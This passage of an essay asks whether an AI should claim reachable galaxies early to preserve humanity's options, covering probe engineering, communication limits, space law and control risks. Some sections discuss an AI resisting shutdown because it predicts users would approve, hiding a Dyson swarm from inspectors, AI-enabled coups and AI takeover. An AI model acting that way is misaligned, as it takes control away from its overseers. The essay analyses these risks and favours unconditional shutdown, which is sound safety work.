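The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which works only for very distant galaxies. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies.

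Faster probes are much harder to stop. With fusion rockets, a probe carrying a 30-gram replicator has to weigh about 14 tonnes to brake from 80 percent of light speed, and more than a billion tonnes to brake from 99 percent. Dust is also a problem, because at 99 percent of light speed a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg would therefore send 40 probes to each galaxy to be confident that one arrived.

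They consider the figures for dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of their design. In their formula, the number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, reaching each of the farthest galaxies would take hundreds of trillions of probes instead of about 31.

*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a speculative essay on the engineering, gives more pessimistic estimates for the probes. It puts their weight at around 50 tonnes each, mostly shielding, and suggests sending 100 or 1,000 to each galaxy. Even so, it estimates that launching trillions of them would take about 0.1 percent of the Sun's energy over a few thousand years.

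A civilization in a hurry would spend more. In *Space races*, Sandberg supposes that it makes a fraction *f* of its matter into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. Their speed, as a fraction of light speed, is then

*v* = √(1 − *f*²)

Probes fly at 87 percent of light speed if half the matter goes into them, 99.5 percent if a tenth does, and 99.995 percent if a hundredth does. The last small gains in speed use up nearly all the matter.

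Stopping to collect fuel nearby can shorten a long journey. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources sends probes directly to targets 200 light-years away, and they arrive in 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years to go directly, but only 214 if it first settled nearby stars and used their resources for a faster launch. Sandberg still concludes that the fuel for such an expansion would be a very small part of the resources it could reach.

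So if the dust is as thin as Armstrong and Sandberg think, the cost of reaching galaxies isn't a serious objection to premise 4.

### Keeping others out

Armstrong and Sandberg also describe something close to holding galaxies in reserve. A civilization that wanted to stop its own dissidents from escaping, or aliens from gaining resources, could place "police probes" in most of the reachable galaxies. The probes could stay there indefinitely without using the galaxies for anything.

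Claimants would need some infrastructure to hold a galaxy, because a rival could land near any of its stars. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a newly arrived replicator could enclose one star, or build small solar collectors on planets in perhaps a dozen systems, and use the energy to send copies to all the other stars. This would leave nearly all the galaxy's matter untouched.

It is less clear how the probes would win a fight. *Space races* assumes that nobody can take a claimed resource by force, because the holder can threaten to destroy it first. The invader would then have used resources on the attack and gained nothing. But an option-preserving AI that carried out this threat would destroy the options it was protecting, so a rival might reasonably doubt that it would do it. The threat also wouldn't deter Carlsmith's locusts, who want to burn the resources anyway.

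### Guarding a star does not stop it burning

A police probe can prevent a rival from taking a star, but the star keeps burning its fuel. To save that fuel, the probe would have to do engineering on the scale of the star.

The usual proposal is star lifting, removing gas from a star's surface so that the pressure in its core falls and fusion slows. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) describes a simulation in which engineers remove 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of gas from the Sun each year, or 13 percent of its mass over 5.1 billion years. This takes about 1 percent of the Sun's energy output, and collecting it requires metal foil made from 0.7 percent of Mercury.

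That would only slow the burning. According to *Lazarus Stars* (2022), removing more mass could turn a star like the Sun into a red dwarf with a tenth of the mass, which would last for trillions of years. Any planet once warm enough for life would then freeze unless someone moved it closer.

Making a star last longer doesn't always save fuel. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, traces the idea of modifying stars to Hubert Reeves. In 1985, he proposed mixing fresh hydrogen into the Sun's core, perhaps with nuclear weapons. This could make the Sun last about ten times as long, but it would burn hydrogen that would otherwise be left over.

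An AI that wanted to save starlight would therefore have to rebuild nearly every star it claimed. If a later civilization could get energy from mass instead, the AI wouldn't need to rebuild the stars, but the loss of starlight also wouldn't be a reason to launch. Either way, that loss gives little support to claiming galaxies early and leaving them as they are.

A probe that reaches another galaxy puts its resources within reach of whoever is there, but the galaxy keeps receding, so people in the Milky Way still lose access to them. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, proposes enclosing stars and using their own energy to push them toward home. He calculates that a civilization could gather stars from more than 100 million light-years away and have several thousand times as much energy as it would otherwise.

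Loeb (2018) objects in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* that no known technology can move stars and Sun-like stars would burn out too soon to be much use in the distant future. He expects civilizations to migrate to large clusters of galaxies, where gravity already holds plenty of stars together.

Sending energy might be easier. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why civilizations might save their resources for a colder universe, considers converting matter into radiation and beaming half of it inward to a receiver such as a black hole. The other half has to go outward to balance the momentum. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* estimates that at most 8 percent of the reachable energy could be brought home, and its method involves feeding whole galaxies into artificial black holes.

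The right way to conserve a galaxy depends on what it will be used for. People who want to run computers should store mass until the universe is colder, when each operation will take less energy. *Space races* cites an estimate that using the resources too early could waste all but one part in 10³⁰ of their value. People who want sunlit planets need stars, and people who want wilderness would object to both plans. If an AI conserves galaxies before humanity has decided what to do with them, it has to choose among these options, and some of its choices will be hard to undo.

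### Sending the decision later

If probes only guard the galaxies they reach and wait for instructions, people at home could take their time deciding how to use those galaxies, because instructions sent by light would travel faster than any probe. This leaves aside whose orders the probes would obey.

A probe that maintains 99 percent of light speed falls about 165 million light-years short of the edge of the affectable universe, and each year of waiting shortens a message's range by about one light-year. People could therefore deliberate for almost 165 million years and still send a message that would eventually reach every probe.

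The message would overtake most probes on the way, just as a later but faster probe would, so they wouldn't have to wait for it. If humanity takes 10,000 years to decide, the message passes the probes about a million light-years out, before they reach Andromeda. If it takes a million years, that happens 99 million light-years out. More than 99.9999 percent of the space the probes are heading for lies beyond that distance, so nearly all of them would receive their instructions before they arrived.

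This is the best argument for premise 5. The speed of light, at least, would not prevent someone from launching first and deciding later how to use the resources.

The figure of 165 million years needs correcting in both directions. It is too long for the most distant probes, because a message sent near the deadline would take an almost unlimited time to reach them, and the expansion of space would stretch its wavelength enormously. Ord notes that some of today's television broadcasts will travel toward the edge of the affectable universe but may be too faint and stretched for anyone there to detect.

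But the figure is too strict for probes that coast, because the expansion of space slows them down. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a probe launched at 99 percent of light speed and left to coast could travel 13.3 billion light-years. With similar assumptions, light could travel 15.4 billion, about 2 billion farther, so people would have roughly 2 billion years to send their decision. However, these probes would reach only about two-thirds of the volume that light could reach, compared with 97 percent for probes that kept up their speed.

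The sender also has to know where to aim. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* points out that astronomers see a galaxy 10 billion light-years away as it was 10 billion years ago, and that a probe would need more than 11 billion years to get there. The launchers could only aim at a region where they expected matter to be, and the probe would have to choose a destination within it. A later message would have to cover the whole region, which would take much more power than a narrow beam.

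The designers also have to decide what a probe should do if no message comes. Humanity might die out, split into factions that send conflicting orders, or never reach a decision. If the probe is instructed to wait forever, nobody will ever use the galaxy. If it is instructed to start building after a billion years, the designers have chosen what to build. Humanity can easily override the default while its messages can still reach the probe, but not after that.

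### Which settlements could report back

Sending a decision to a distant craft is easier than communicating with it in both directions. Ord observes that a craft can travel at most about 8 billion light-years, half the radius of the affectable universe, and still get a signal home. Beyond that distance, it can still receive messages for a while, but its replies can never reach home.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, extends this to slower expansion and longer exchanges. If a civilization expands at a constant fraction *v* of light speed, the share of its final volume in which a new settlement can exchange at least *n* messages with home, starting with its own report, is

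1 / (1 + *v* × *n*)³

If a civilization expands at 99 percent of light speed, settlements in about 13 percent of the volume it reaches can send a report, and settlements in only about 4 percent can also receive a reply. Expanding more slowly raises these percentages, and at 26 percent of light speed, half the settlements can report. But a civilization that slow reaches so much less space that far fewer settlements can report in total.

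The number of messages a settlement could exchange with home depends greatly on its distance. Within the Local Group, the expansion of space sets no limit. A settlement in the nearest large galaxy outside the group could exchange about 2,770 messages with home, and one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange about 70.

These limits matter when the right decision depends on what a probe finds. Suppose it discovers a planet with simple life in a galaxy and sends a message home asking whether to leave the whole region alone. In about 96 percent of the volume, no answer could ever reach it. Humanity can think for a long time and still send those probes general rules, but it can't decide what to do with the particular places they find.

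Olson also asks why anyone would settle galaxies whose settlers could never report back. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would gain nothing from settling them. He compares these settlements to distant descendants, whom people care about without expecting to meet. For an option-preserving AI, this again raises the question of whose options count. Most of the galaxies it could claim would provide options to the people who end up living there, and hardly any to the people who stay at home.

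### What an early claim settles anyway

People could order a probe to shut down, but they probably couldn't bring it back, because a coasting probe carries only enough fuel to stop. Shutting it down also wouldn't undo anything it had already built.

Self-replicating probes would spread any error in their original design, even if they copied their instructions faithfully. Armstrong and Sandberg expect replicators to reach nearly every star in two or three generations, which would leave little opportunity for their goals to drift, and good error correction would reduce drift further. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* assumes that the designers have solved the problem of giving probes the right goals before launch, and acknowledges that people would otherwise have little control over what the probes did.

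A correction could overtake the probes just as a decision could, but it would fail if the mistake was in the part that receives messages or decides whether to obey them. People would also have to discover the mistake, and most of the probes could never send back evidence of it. People could monitor identical probes kept at home, but those wouldn't have spent billions of years in space or been exposed to whatever the distant probes had encountered.

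Early rules for dividing galaxies might also be hard to change. Sandberg warns in *Space races* that nobody can enforce coordination over such distances, so bad ground rules, or none, could lead to enormous waste after settlements lose contact. Even if an AI didn't assign each galaxy an owner, it would still have to tell its probes what to do when two groups claimed the same galaxy, and the settlements might keep following that rule long after humanity had thought of a better one.

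Finally, an early claim removes the option of leaving the cosmos untouched, and it does so as soon as the probes arrive. Some environmental philosophers value natural processes that no technological civilization has altered, even where there is no life. A few small probes would hardly change a galaxy physically, but if they stop any species that evolves there from spreading, they greatly change the galaxy's future.

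### Preserving Earth and transforming the rest

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022), Baum and Owe of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, propose a way to satisfy both people who want to preserve things and people who want to improve them. They imagine a genie that can do anything physics allows but can't reason about morality. They suggest asking it to preserve Earth and its surroundings for humans and other life, and to rearrange the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the most moral value.

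Neither side would have to give up much, because the preserved region could include the entire Milky Way and still leave billions of galaxies to transform. Baum and Owe think this compromise might also prevent a war over what to do with the cosmos. If people couldn't agree on what was most valuable, each faction could have its own share. The plan could also set aside preserves around other inhabited planets.

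One objection is that if transforming matter creates so much value, there is no good reason to spare Earth. Baum and Owe favour their compromise but admit that they can't definitively reject this argument. Another objection is that the transformation might go wrong. For example, an AI meant to maximize happiness might fill the cosmos with smiley faces. They reply that Earth would still survive as a hedge, but concede that it might not if the boundary around it failed.

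They are more dismissive of people who want to preserve the whole cosmos. They argue that since it would be almost unthinkable to turn Earth into another dead planet, it seems clearly good to turn dead planets into Earths. This doesn't follow, because someone can think it terrible to destroy a living world without thinking that anyone ought to create more of them, just as it is wrong to kill a person but not wrong to have no children. For people who value an untouched universe, a plan that preserves one galaxy out of billions is barely a compromise.

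Baum and Owe also mention postponing the decision, but leave the merits of doing so for others to evaluate. This is the most important objection for an option-preserving AI, since their plan would decide the fate of nearly everything at once. Guarding the galaxies without transforming them would decide less, but it would still rule out leaving them alone. People can put off settling a galaxy, as long as they set out before it recedes too far, but they can't make it untouched again afterward. If the AI gives any weight to the wish for an untouched universe, it has a reason to hold back its probes while humanity decides.

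## How much control early expansion gives to the AI and to those who direct it

Premise 6 is that the benefits of early claims outweigh the harm from the control they give to the AI and its directors. Owning a galaxy billions of light-years away gives nobody power over people on Earth, because nothing sent from it could arrive for billions of years, if ever. The power comes from the industry that launches the probes, which has to exist before any probe leaves and is located in the Solar System, where everyone lives.

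Much of the control that early expansion would give an AI comes from launching quickly, because faster launches require it to control more energy. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-braked probes would need about six hours of power from mirrors surrounding the Sun. To finish launching them within a decade, an AI would need mirrors that caught one part in 15,000 of the Sun's light, or about 150,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If it spread the launches over 10,000 years, it would need only 150 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the delay would lose at most 0.0002 percent of the reachable galaxies.

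### From a claim to control

Someone could control most of the Solar System's energy without ruling humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it would fail. People could lose these means of correction one after another during an early expansion.

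Inspection would probably be the first check to fail. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone describes how someone could pass off the start of a Dyson swarm as asteroid mining. The solar panels would be millimetres thick and nearly invisible when turned edge-on to Earth, and the mining could happen on the far side of the Sun. Stone gives this only about a 20 percent chance of working, and doesn't expect the deception to last long if it does.

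An AI with permission to launch wouldn't need to hide, but people would still depend on machines to tell them what it was building, and those machines might share its flaws. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the language-model services that businesses used through APIs, and warns that many organisations could therefore fail together.

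People would also lose the ability to shut the AI down. Leicht's *escape velocity* considers a much smaller step, several companies' plans to run AI chips on satellites. A government can cut the power to a datacentre on Earth or send in troops. It would keep its legal authority over a company whose chips were in orbit, but if the company or the AI stopped responding, the government could do little except shoot the satellites down. A factory on Mercury would be much harder to attack, because it would never be closer to Earth than about 77 million kilometres, while the satellites would be only 500 to 600 kilometres up.

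In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that seized the rest would control more than 99.9 percent of all resources in use. Davidson isn't sure that anyone could seize so much. A country with 60 percent of the world's output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if other countries anticipated the attempt. But even seizing a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent.

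This has happened on a smaller scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology. Modern Russia still owes much of its power to that land.

Anyone who owned so much energy would have many ways to pressure others. Stone notes that someone could shade a competitor's solar panels by building closer to the Sun. Enough panels in the right place could also dim the sunlight on Earth, so their owner could threaten everyone without building anything that looked like a weapon.

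The factories and probes would obey whoever held the command keys, the codes that prove an order is genuine. These keys might be short enough to copy onto a card. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, and an automated workforce removes that limit. Forethought, summarising work by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI-enabled coups, lists three dangers. AI systems could be loyal to individual leaders instead of institutions, they could have loyalties that nobody can detect, and a small group could have sole access to the AI that is best at strategy, hacking or weapons design. A launch programme would be exposed to all three.

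Finally, there may be no rival left to challenge whoever expands first. *Could space debris block access to outer space* raises the possibility that a powerful first mover could leave Earth and stop others from following, much as militaries plan to hit missiles soon after launch. Debris might be a poor way to do this, since better shielding could protect spacecraft, and the added weight would be large but manageable. But an AI that had claimed the galaxies for humanity would have a reason to find a better way, because any launch by others would threaten its claims.

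*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes democratic control as running in both directions. Voters can remove leaders who displease them, and a government can restrain voters, for instance by limiting what they may say. AI can help whoever is already in power to prevail. Leaders who relied on machines in space for energy, labour and military force would have much less to fear from voters, taxpayers or strikers.

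People could permanently lose control even if no one had bad intentions at the start. This could happen because the AI stopped accepting correction, because a few people directed an AI that fully accepted it, or because everyone followed a rule that seemed sensible at the time.

### An AI that escapes correction

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, redirection and shutdown by the people responsible for it. An option-preserving AI needs to be corrigible because its purpose is to leave decisions to others. In the comments on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai argued that there is a "fundamental tension" between corrigibility and long-term success in a competition. Dai reasoned that people neglect the distant future and can't follow very subtle plans, so a rival AI could exploit an AI that deferred to its users' present wishes.

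Christiano replied that he had in mind broader wishes than starting a car company because car companies are profitable. People also currently want an AI to make them money and keep them in control of it, or more generally to gather flexible influence they can use to get what they want. An AI that does this respects its users' present wishes and can compete as hard as any other. A natural strategy for such an AI, he said, is to get into a good position to influence the world and "ask the user later". The proposal to claim galaxies and hold them in reserve is an extreme case of this strategy.

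Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano's earlier writing had used much narrower examples, such as an AI that learns its user wants to get an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It seemed to Dai that Christiano meant narrow wishes when arguing that the AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

Christiano clarified that he meant the wishes users would have on reflection. The clarification was necessary because users may not be able to tell which resources will be useful, or even whether they are still in control. This is certainly true of someone on Earth who nominally commands billions of probes.

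But Dai pointed out that, even with this clarification, the AI will resist being switched off if it believes its users would, on reflection, want it to keep running. It could also learn correctly that people want it to be corrigible today, but reason badly about what they would want on reflection and wrongly conclude that they would prefer it not to be. Christiano answered that it might be wise to guard against such errors by enforcing corrigibility in all cases, even where users wouldn't want it on reflection. He agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and thought failure was most likely there.

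Christiano's broad reading of people's wishes answers the worry about competitiveness, but the AI is safe to launch with only if the off switch works regardless of what the AI predicts. An AI that overrules a shutdown order because it expects its users to thank it later has taken the final decision away from them, even if its prediction is correct.

An unconditional off switch makes an AI less competitive, because people will sometimes use it when they shouldn't. This hardly matters when nobody is racing, because wrongly shutting the AI down for a century would lose about 2 in every 100 million reachable galaxies. The tension Dai describes is therefore serious mainly when there is a rival on Earth.

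A kill switch for AI in space has to work at a distance. Leicht argues that governments should insist on remote oversight and a kill switch before anyone puts dangerous amounts of computing power in orbit. A very cautious version would be a dead man's switch, which stops the chips unless someone on Earth keeps sending permission, so an AI couldn't avoid shutdown by ignoring messages. Probes could have one too, but those in distant galaxies would shut down for good once permission could no longer reach them.

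People could lose control of the AI and still survive. Forethought considers an AI that cares about humans to some degree, takes over without violence and leaves them a flourishing society on Earth, while it controls everything beyond the Solar System. People might be quite happy with this, but they would have lost nearly every option the AI was supposed to protect, if we measure options by resources.

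### A small group with an obedient AI

A working off switch protects people from the AI, but it gives great power to whoever holds the switch. Leicht therefore warns against improvising one in an emergency and leaving it with an executive that nobody can restrain.

Davidson has estimated how a single company could outgrow the rest of the world without going to space. Suppose it has a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI and acquires a trillion dollars' worth of machinery. If the machinery doubled every month for nine months, it would be worth 512 trillion dollars, more than the roughly 400 trillion dollars of productive capital that everyone else owns. Davidson originally thought such fast growth unlikely, expecting a doubling to take about a year at first, but later found it more plausible if AI had first improved itself well beyond human level. A government would also have strong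 reasons to intervene. Under the launch proposal, however, the authorities would ask for this kind of growth and protect the industry from interference.

The group in charge might intend to hand over the galaxies once humanity has finished deliberating. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how decisions this century could have permanent effects, accepts that even a global dictator might give up power or think carefully about what is right. But it doubts that many would, because people who win contests for power are more likely than others to be narcissistic or sadistic, and a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees.

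The essay also explains how temporary power can become permanent through what it calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. At each stage the leaders have a respectable reason to stay, because they can protect whatever they value better with power than without it. Custodians of humanity's galaxies would have an especially good excuse, since they could always say that the deliberation wasn't finished.

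Humanity's custodians could also influence what it finally decides. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of the AIs they create, and perhaps of their own children. Rulers with that ability wouldn't need to spy on their citizens, because they could fill the world with citizens who approved of them. Even if humanity were then free to choose what to do with all the galaxies, it might choose what its custodians had wanted from the beginning.

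### A good rule that nobody can change

Control can be permanent without a dictator. Forethought describes how a government could make a constitution last indefinitely. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and give it command of the robots that enforce the law. It would store copies of the AI in several places and occasionally run the original to check that the working copies still interpret the constitution the same way.

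A fleet of probes guarding humanity's claims could similarly enforce a rule for dividing the stars. A first-come, first-served rule favours whoever is strongest when settlement begins, and an auction favours whoever is richest. Even a more principled procedure could rest on a moral mistake.

For millions of years, messages could still catch up with the probes, so humanity could in theory correct a bad rule, but it might not do so in practice. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that technologies often become locked in for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as sunk costs, the need to coordinate, organisational routines and small early accidents. By the time humanity finished deliberating, people would have made plans around the provisional rule, and those who expected to gain from it would defend it.

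Forethought recommends that major new laws expire unless someone renews them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the terms were temporary, and negotiations to replace them started after five years. Expiry dates would help with rules that people on Earth enforce, but a probe out of contact would still need a default that never expires.

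### The break-even calculation

Let *s* be the share of the cosmic endowment that early claims would save, *p* the added chance that they cause humanity to lose control permanently, and *L* the share it would then lose. Early claiming is worthwhile only if

*s* > *p* × *L*

so the largest acceptable added risk is *s* / *L*. The table gives this figure for claims made now instead of a century from now. The alien neighbours are the ones humanity would meet in a billion years.

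| What threatens the resources | Share saved | Acceptable risk of losing everything | Acceptable risk of losing half | Acceptable risk of losing a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion of space only | 2 in 100 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Alien neighbours | 15 in 100 million | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 670,000 |
| 10% chance that a rival from Earth takes half | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |

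If an AI escapes correction and keeps the galaxies for itself, the natural assumption is that all their value is lost. A clumsy rule for dividing them might lose a tenth of it. If a small group of rulers controlled the galaxies, the loss could be anywhere in between, depending on what the rulers did and how much it matters that nobody else had a say.

Without rivals from Earth, the case for early claims fails in every column. It would require showing that giving an AI 150,000 times Earth's sunlight adds less than one chance in 50 million of losing control of it, and nobody could show that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that leading experts consider the risk of an AI takeover substantial, and that the problem of controlling advanced AI has no widely accepted solution. Even an added risk of 1 in 1,000 would be 50,000 times too high. Allowing for alien neighbours makes the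 acceptable risk about eight times larger, which is not nearly enough to change the conclusion.

A rival from Earth changes the answer. With an assumed 10 percent chance of a rival who takes half, the acceptable risk of losing everything is 5 percent, and someone could reasonably believe that a careful launch would add less than that. But the acceptable risk depends on the assumed chance of a rival. If that chance were 1 percent, the acceptable risk would be 1 in 200, and if it were 0.1 percent, 1 in 2,000. The chance would have to fall to about 1 in 3 million before the rival on Earth mattered as little as the aliens.

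The table assumes that launching always stops the rival. If it worked only half the time, the acceptable risk of 5 percent would fall to 2.5 percent. There is also less to save if humanity might lose control anyway. If humanity had a 50 percent chance of losing everything even if the AI waited, all the acceptable risks of total loss would halve.

An AI should also be much more reluctant to gamble all the galaxies to save half of them if it sees diminishing returns in galaxies than if it values each one equally. On the logarithmic measure, losing half the stars lowers humanity's score by only one bit out of 68, while being left with a single star lowers it to zero. Avoiding a 10 percent chance of the smaller loss therefore justifies accepting only about a 1 in 700 chance of the larger one.

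If a rival country would use its half of the stars about as well as anyone, its victory is a smaller loss than the table assumes. To be consistent, someone who counts rule by a foreign government as a total loss should also ask why rule by the AI's directors would be any better for the billions of people who didn't choose them.

### If someone less careful goes first

Supporters of early claims have the strong reply that somebody will control the launch industry, and if careful people refuse to build it, careless people will build and control it instead.

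The same calculation shows when the careful side should launch first. If it waits, there is a chance *r* that a careless rival launches first and takes everything. If that happens, there is a chance *c* that humanity permanently loses control. Let *k* be the chance of the same disaster if the careful side launches. Launching is better when *k* is less than *r* × *c*. If the rival is 90 percent likely to launch first and 50 percent likely to then cause a disaster, the careful side should launch if its own risk is below 45 percent. If the rival is only 10 percent likely to launch first and *c* is unchanged, the limit is 5 percent.

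So the reply holds when a rival is close to launching, nobody can stop it or reach a deal with it, and launching first would beat it. The side that claims to be more careful must also be right about that, which is hard for it to judge because nearly everyone in a race believes they are more careful than their rivals.

Suppose two sides each put the risk of disaster at 5 percent if they launch and 50 percent if the other side does, when both risks are really 20 percent. Each also thinks there is an even chance that the other will launch if it waits. Launching then seems to carry a 5 percent risk and waiting a 25 percent risk, so each decides to launch. With the true figures, each would have seen a 20 percent risk from launching and a 10 percent risk from waiting, and would have waited.

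Races also tend to favor people who are less careful about safety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that when safety slows growth, whoever takes the most shortcuts gets ahead, and the more conscientious feel pressure to lower their standards to keep up. A side that is able to launch first therefore has some reason to suspect that it leads because it took shortcuts.

In an exchange with Dai, Christiano was particularly worried that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. He contrasted this with dropping out of the competition, which leaves unaligned AIs with a larger share of influence but doesn't hand them one's own. A careful side that launches with an AI it has misjudged brings about the outcome it feared from its rival.

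Forethought argues that a country well ahead of its competitors can slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead. By the same reasoning, a careful side that is far ahead can wait and watch before launching. Launching early wouldn't let it win if it were far behind. The argument for launching early is therefore most convincing in a close race, which is also when the careful side has the least time to check that its AI will obey.

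## Ways to keep cosmic resources open without an early claim

Having an AI claim every reachable galaxy is one way to keep those galaxies available, but other arrangements might do so without giving anyone as much control. People have proposed a pause on leaving the Solar System, rules agreed before anyone launches, an AI enforcer aboard every probe, and a staged division of the stars.

All of these arrangements delay expansion, so some galaxies would recede out of reach and aliens might claim others, but even a million-year wait would probably lose less than 1 percent of the reachable resources. Unless an arrangement postpones expansion for tens of millions of years, its merits depend mostly on whether anyone on Earth can cheat and how powerful its enforcers become.

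### A pause during the long reflection

Ord and MacAskill propose a long reflection, during which humanity would put off irreversible steps. Sending probes to other stars is such a step, so their proposal leads naturally to a pause on leaving the Solar System.

Robin Hanson objects that such a pause would need something like a world government. The ban would have to bind everyone able to build a probe, including people who think the reflection is a waste of time and people born long after it began. Some authority would have to monitor them all and be able to overrule any of them.

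A government able to enforce a pause on interstellar settlement might never end it, because the first settlers to leave would be the first people it couldn't govern. If there is a 1 percent chance that the pause becomes permanent, the expected loss is 1 percent of all resources beyond the Solar System. That is 500,000 times what humanity loses to the expansion of space in a century. An AI that aims to preserve humanity's options should therefore give more weight to whether anyone can end a pause than to how long it lasts.

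States have kept some bans without a world government. The Antarctic Treaty has frozen territorial claims in Antarctica since 1961, though nobody has yet had much to gain by breaking it. Agreements about weapons are a harder test. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed deal between the United States and China on AI, notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

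A pause with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year has only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. For a 90 percent chance, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1 percent. Ordinary diplomacy might sustain a pause for a few decades, but Hanson's objection is hard to answer if the pause is meant to last 10,000 years.

### What the enforcers would have to catch

The power needed to enforce a pause depends on how easily someone could launch in secret. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probes, flying at half the speed of light, would carry about as much energy as the world now uses in ten months. A machine that could launch it would be hard to hide. Anyone racing for distant galaxies would need even more energy, because they would want many probes, and faster ones.

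Small, slow probes are another matter. A large power station produces enough energy in half a day to send 10 kilograms on its way at 1 percent of light speed, and no inspectors could be sure of noticing that. But the probe would take more than 400 years to reach even the nearest star, and a pursuer flying at half the speed of light could get there in less than nine. The authorities would have centuries to discover the launch and send something after it. (The ban would need an exception for pursuit, and somebody trustworthy would have to control the pursuing craft.)

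The enforcers therefore don't have to see everything. They have to notice large concentrations of energy and stop anyone from using them to launch.

A pause on leaving the Solar System has to come with limits on what resources anyone may take inside it. A ban on departures alone would still allow the most dangerous concentration of resources, because the owner of a Dyson swarm could end the pause at will.

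These limits would also make the pause easier to enforce. Forethought estimates that an agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources in the near term could lower the ceiling on industrial growth by roughly nine orders of magnitude. Inspectors would then only have to keep up with industries that run on the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Forethought thinks rivals might keep to such limits without a common ruler. If the United States pledged to add only a certain amount of power generation each year and kept its pledge, China could do the same. Each side could see the other's new power stations and retaliate before falling far behind, which makes cooperation much easier than in a race that one secret launch would decide. This works only while neither side is strong enough to ignore retaliation.

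### Rules agreed before anyone launches

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty already bars national appropriation of outer space "by claim of sovereignty", through use or occupation, or by "any other means".

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty would seem to forbid a state from sending an AI to claim galaxies on its behalf. It makes no exception for a state that promises to decide later how to use them. Article I also guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies, whereas claiming a galaxy, in the sense relevant here, means being able to keep others out.

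The law is less clear about companies and extracted material. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, an essay defending space as a commons, reports that until recently the treaty was usually interpreted as ruling out private as well as national appropriation, since private property normally depends on a state to guarantee it. It adds that this interpretation covered extracted resources as well as land. Washington Examiner's *Space travel’s new frontier*, an opinion piece, argues that only the ban on national appropriation is clearly defined, and urges the United States to renegotiate the treaty so that individuals and companies can own land on celestial bodies.

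The question of who owns extracted material matters especially for self-replicating probes, because a probe can turn an asteroid into copies of itself without anyone claiming to own the asteroid. If people may keep whatever they extract, someone could use up an entire star system without "appropriating" it.

Governments are still discussing the much smaller problem of mining nearby celestial bodies. The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) set up a working group on space resources in 2022 and gave it five years, according to the Space Treaty Project, which campaigns for a new agreement. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes a meeting on 24 September 2026 as the first of six that the committee had planned between its regular sessions.

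The Moon Agreement was an earlier attempt to go further, but it failed. It called for an international regime to govern the exploitation of resources once exploitation was about to become feasible. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *Equity in the Space Frontier*, it has only 17 parties, none of them a major space power. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* that the institutions built during the Cold War to govern space no longer work effectively.

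Forethought suggests starting with changes that hardly anyone would oppose today. A new space law could allow travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. Broader restrictions could take effect automatically if AI began to improve explosively, or once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Countries might accept these conditional restrictions more readily than an immediate ban, because most don't expect the conditions to be met soon.

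The same lack of interest is a reason to worry. Forethought expects perhaps only a few years between governments realising that widespread settlement is coming and the settlement itself. It thinks that without a rule in place, the stars could easily go to whoever grabs them, a default it calls "seizers keepers". Few people are preparing for this. At the time of its profile of the field, 80,000 Hours estimated that 400 to 500 people worked on space governance, fewer than five of whom were doing research with the long-term future in mind.

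Agreed rules concentrate less control than a fleet of claimants would, because the signatories share the authority to change them, but the rules are weak against cheats. A state can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice, and Universe Today's *The Outer Space Treaty was Signed in 1967* reports a researcher's warning that people will find the treaty easier to ignore once they are light-years from any supervisor. Enforcing the rules means stopping unauthorised probes before they leave, which requires the same inspectors as a pause.

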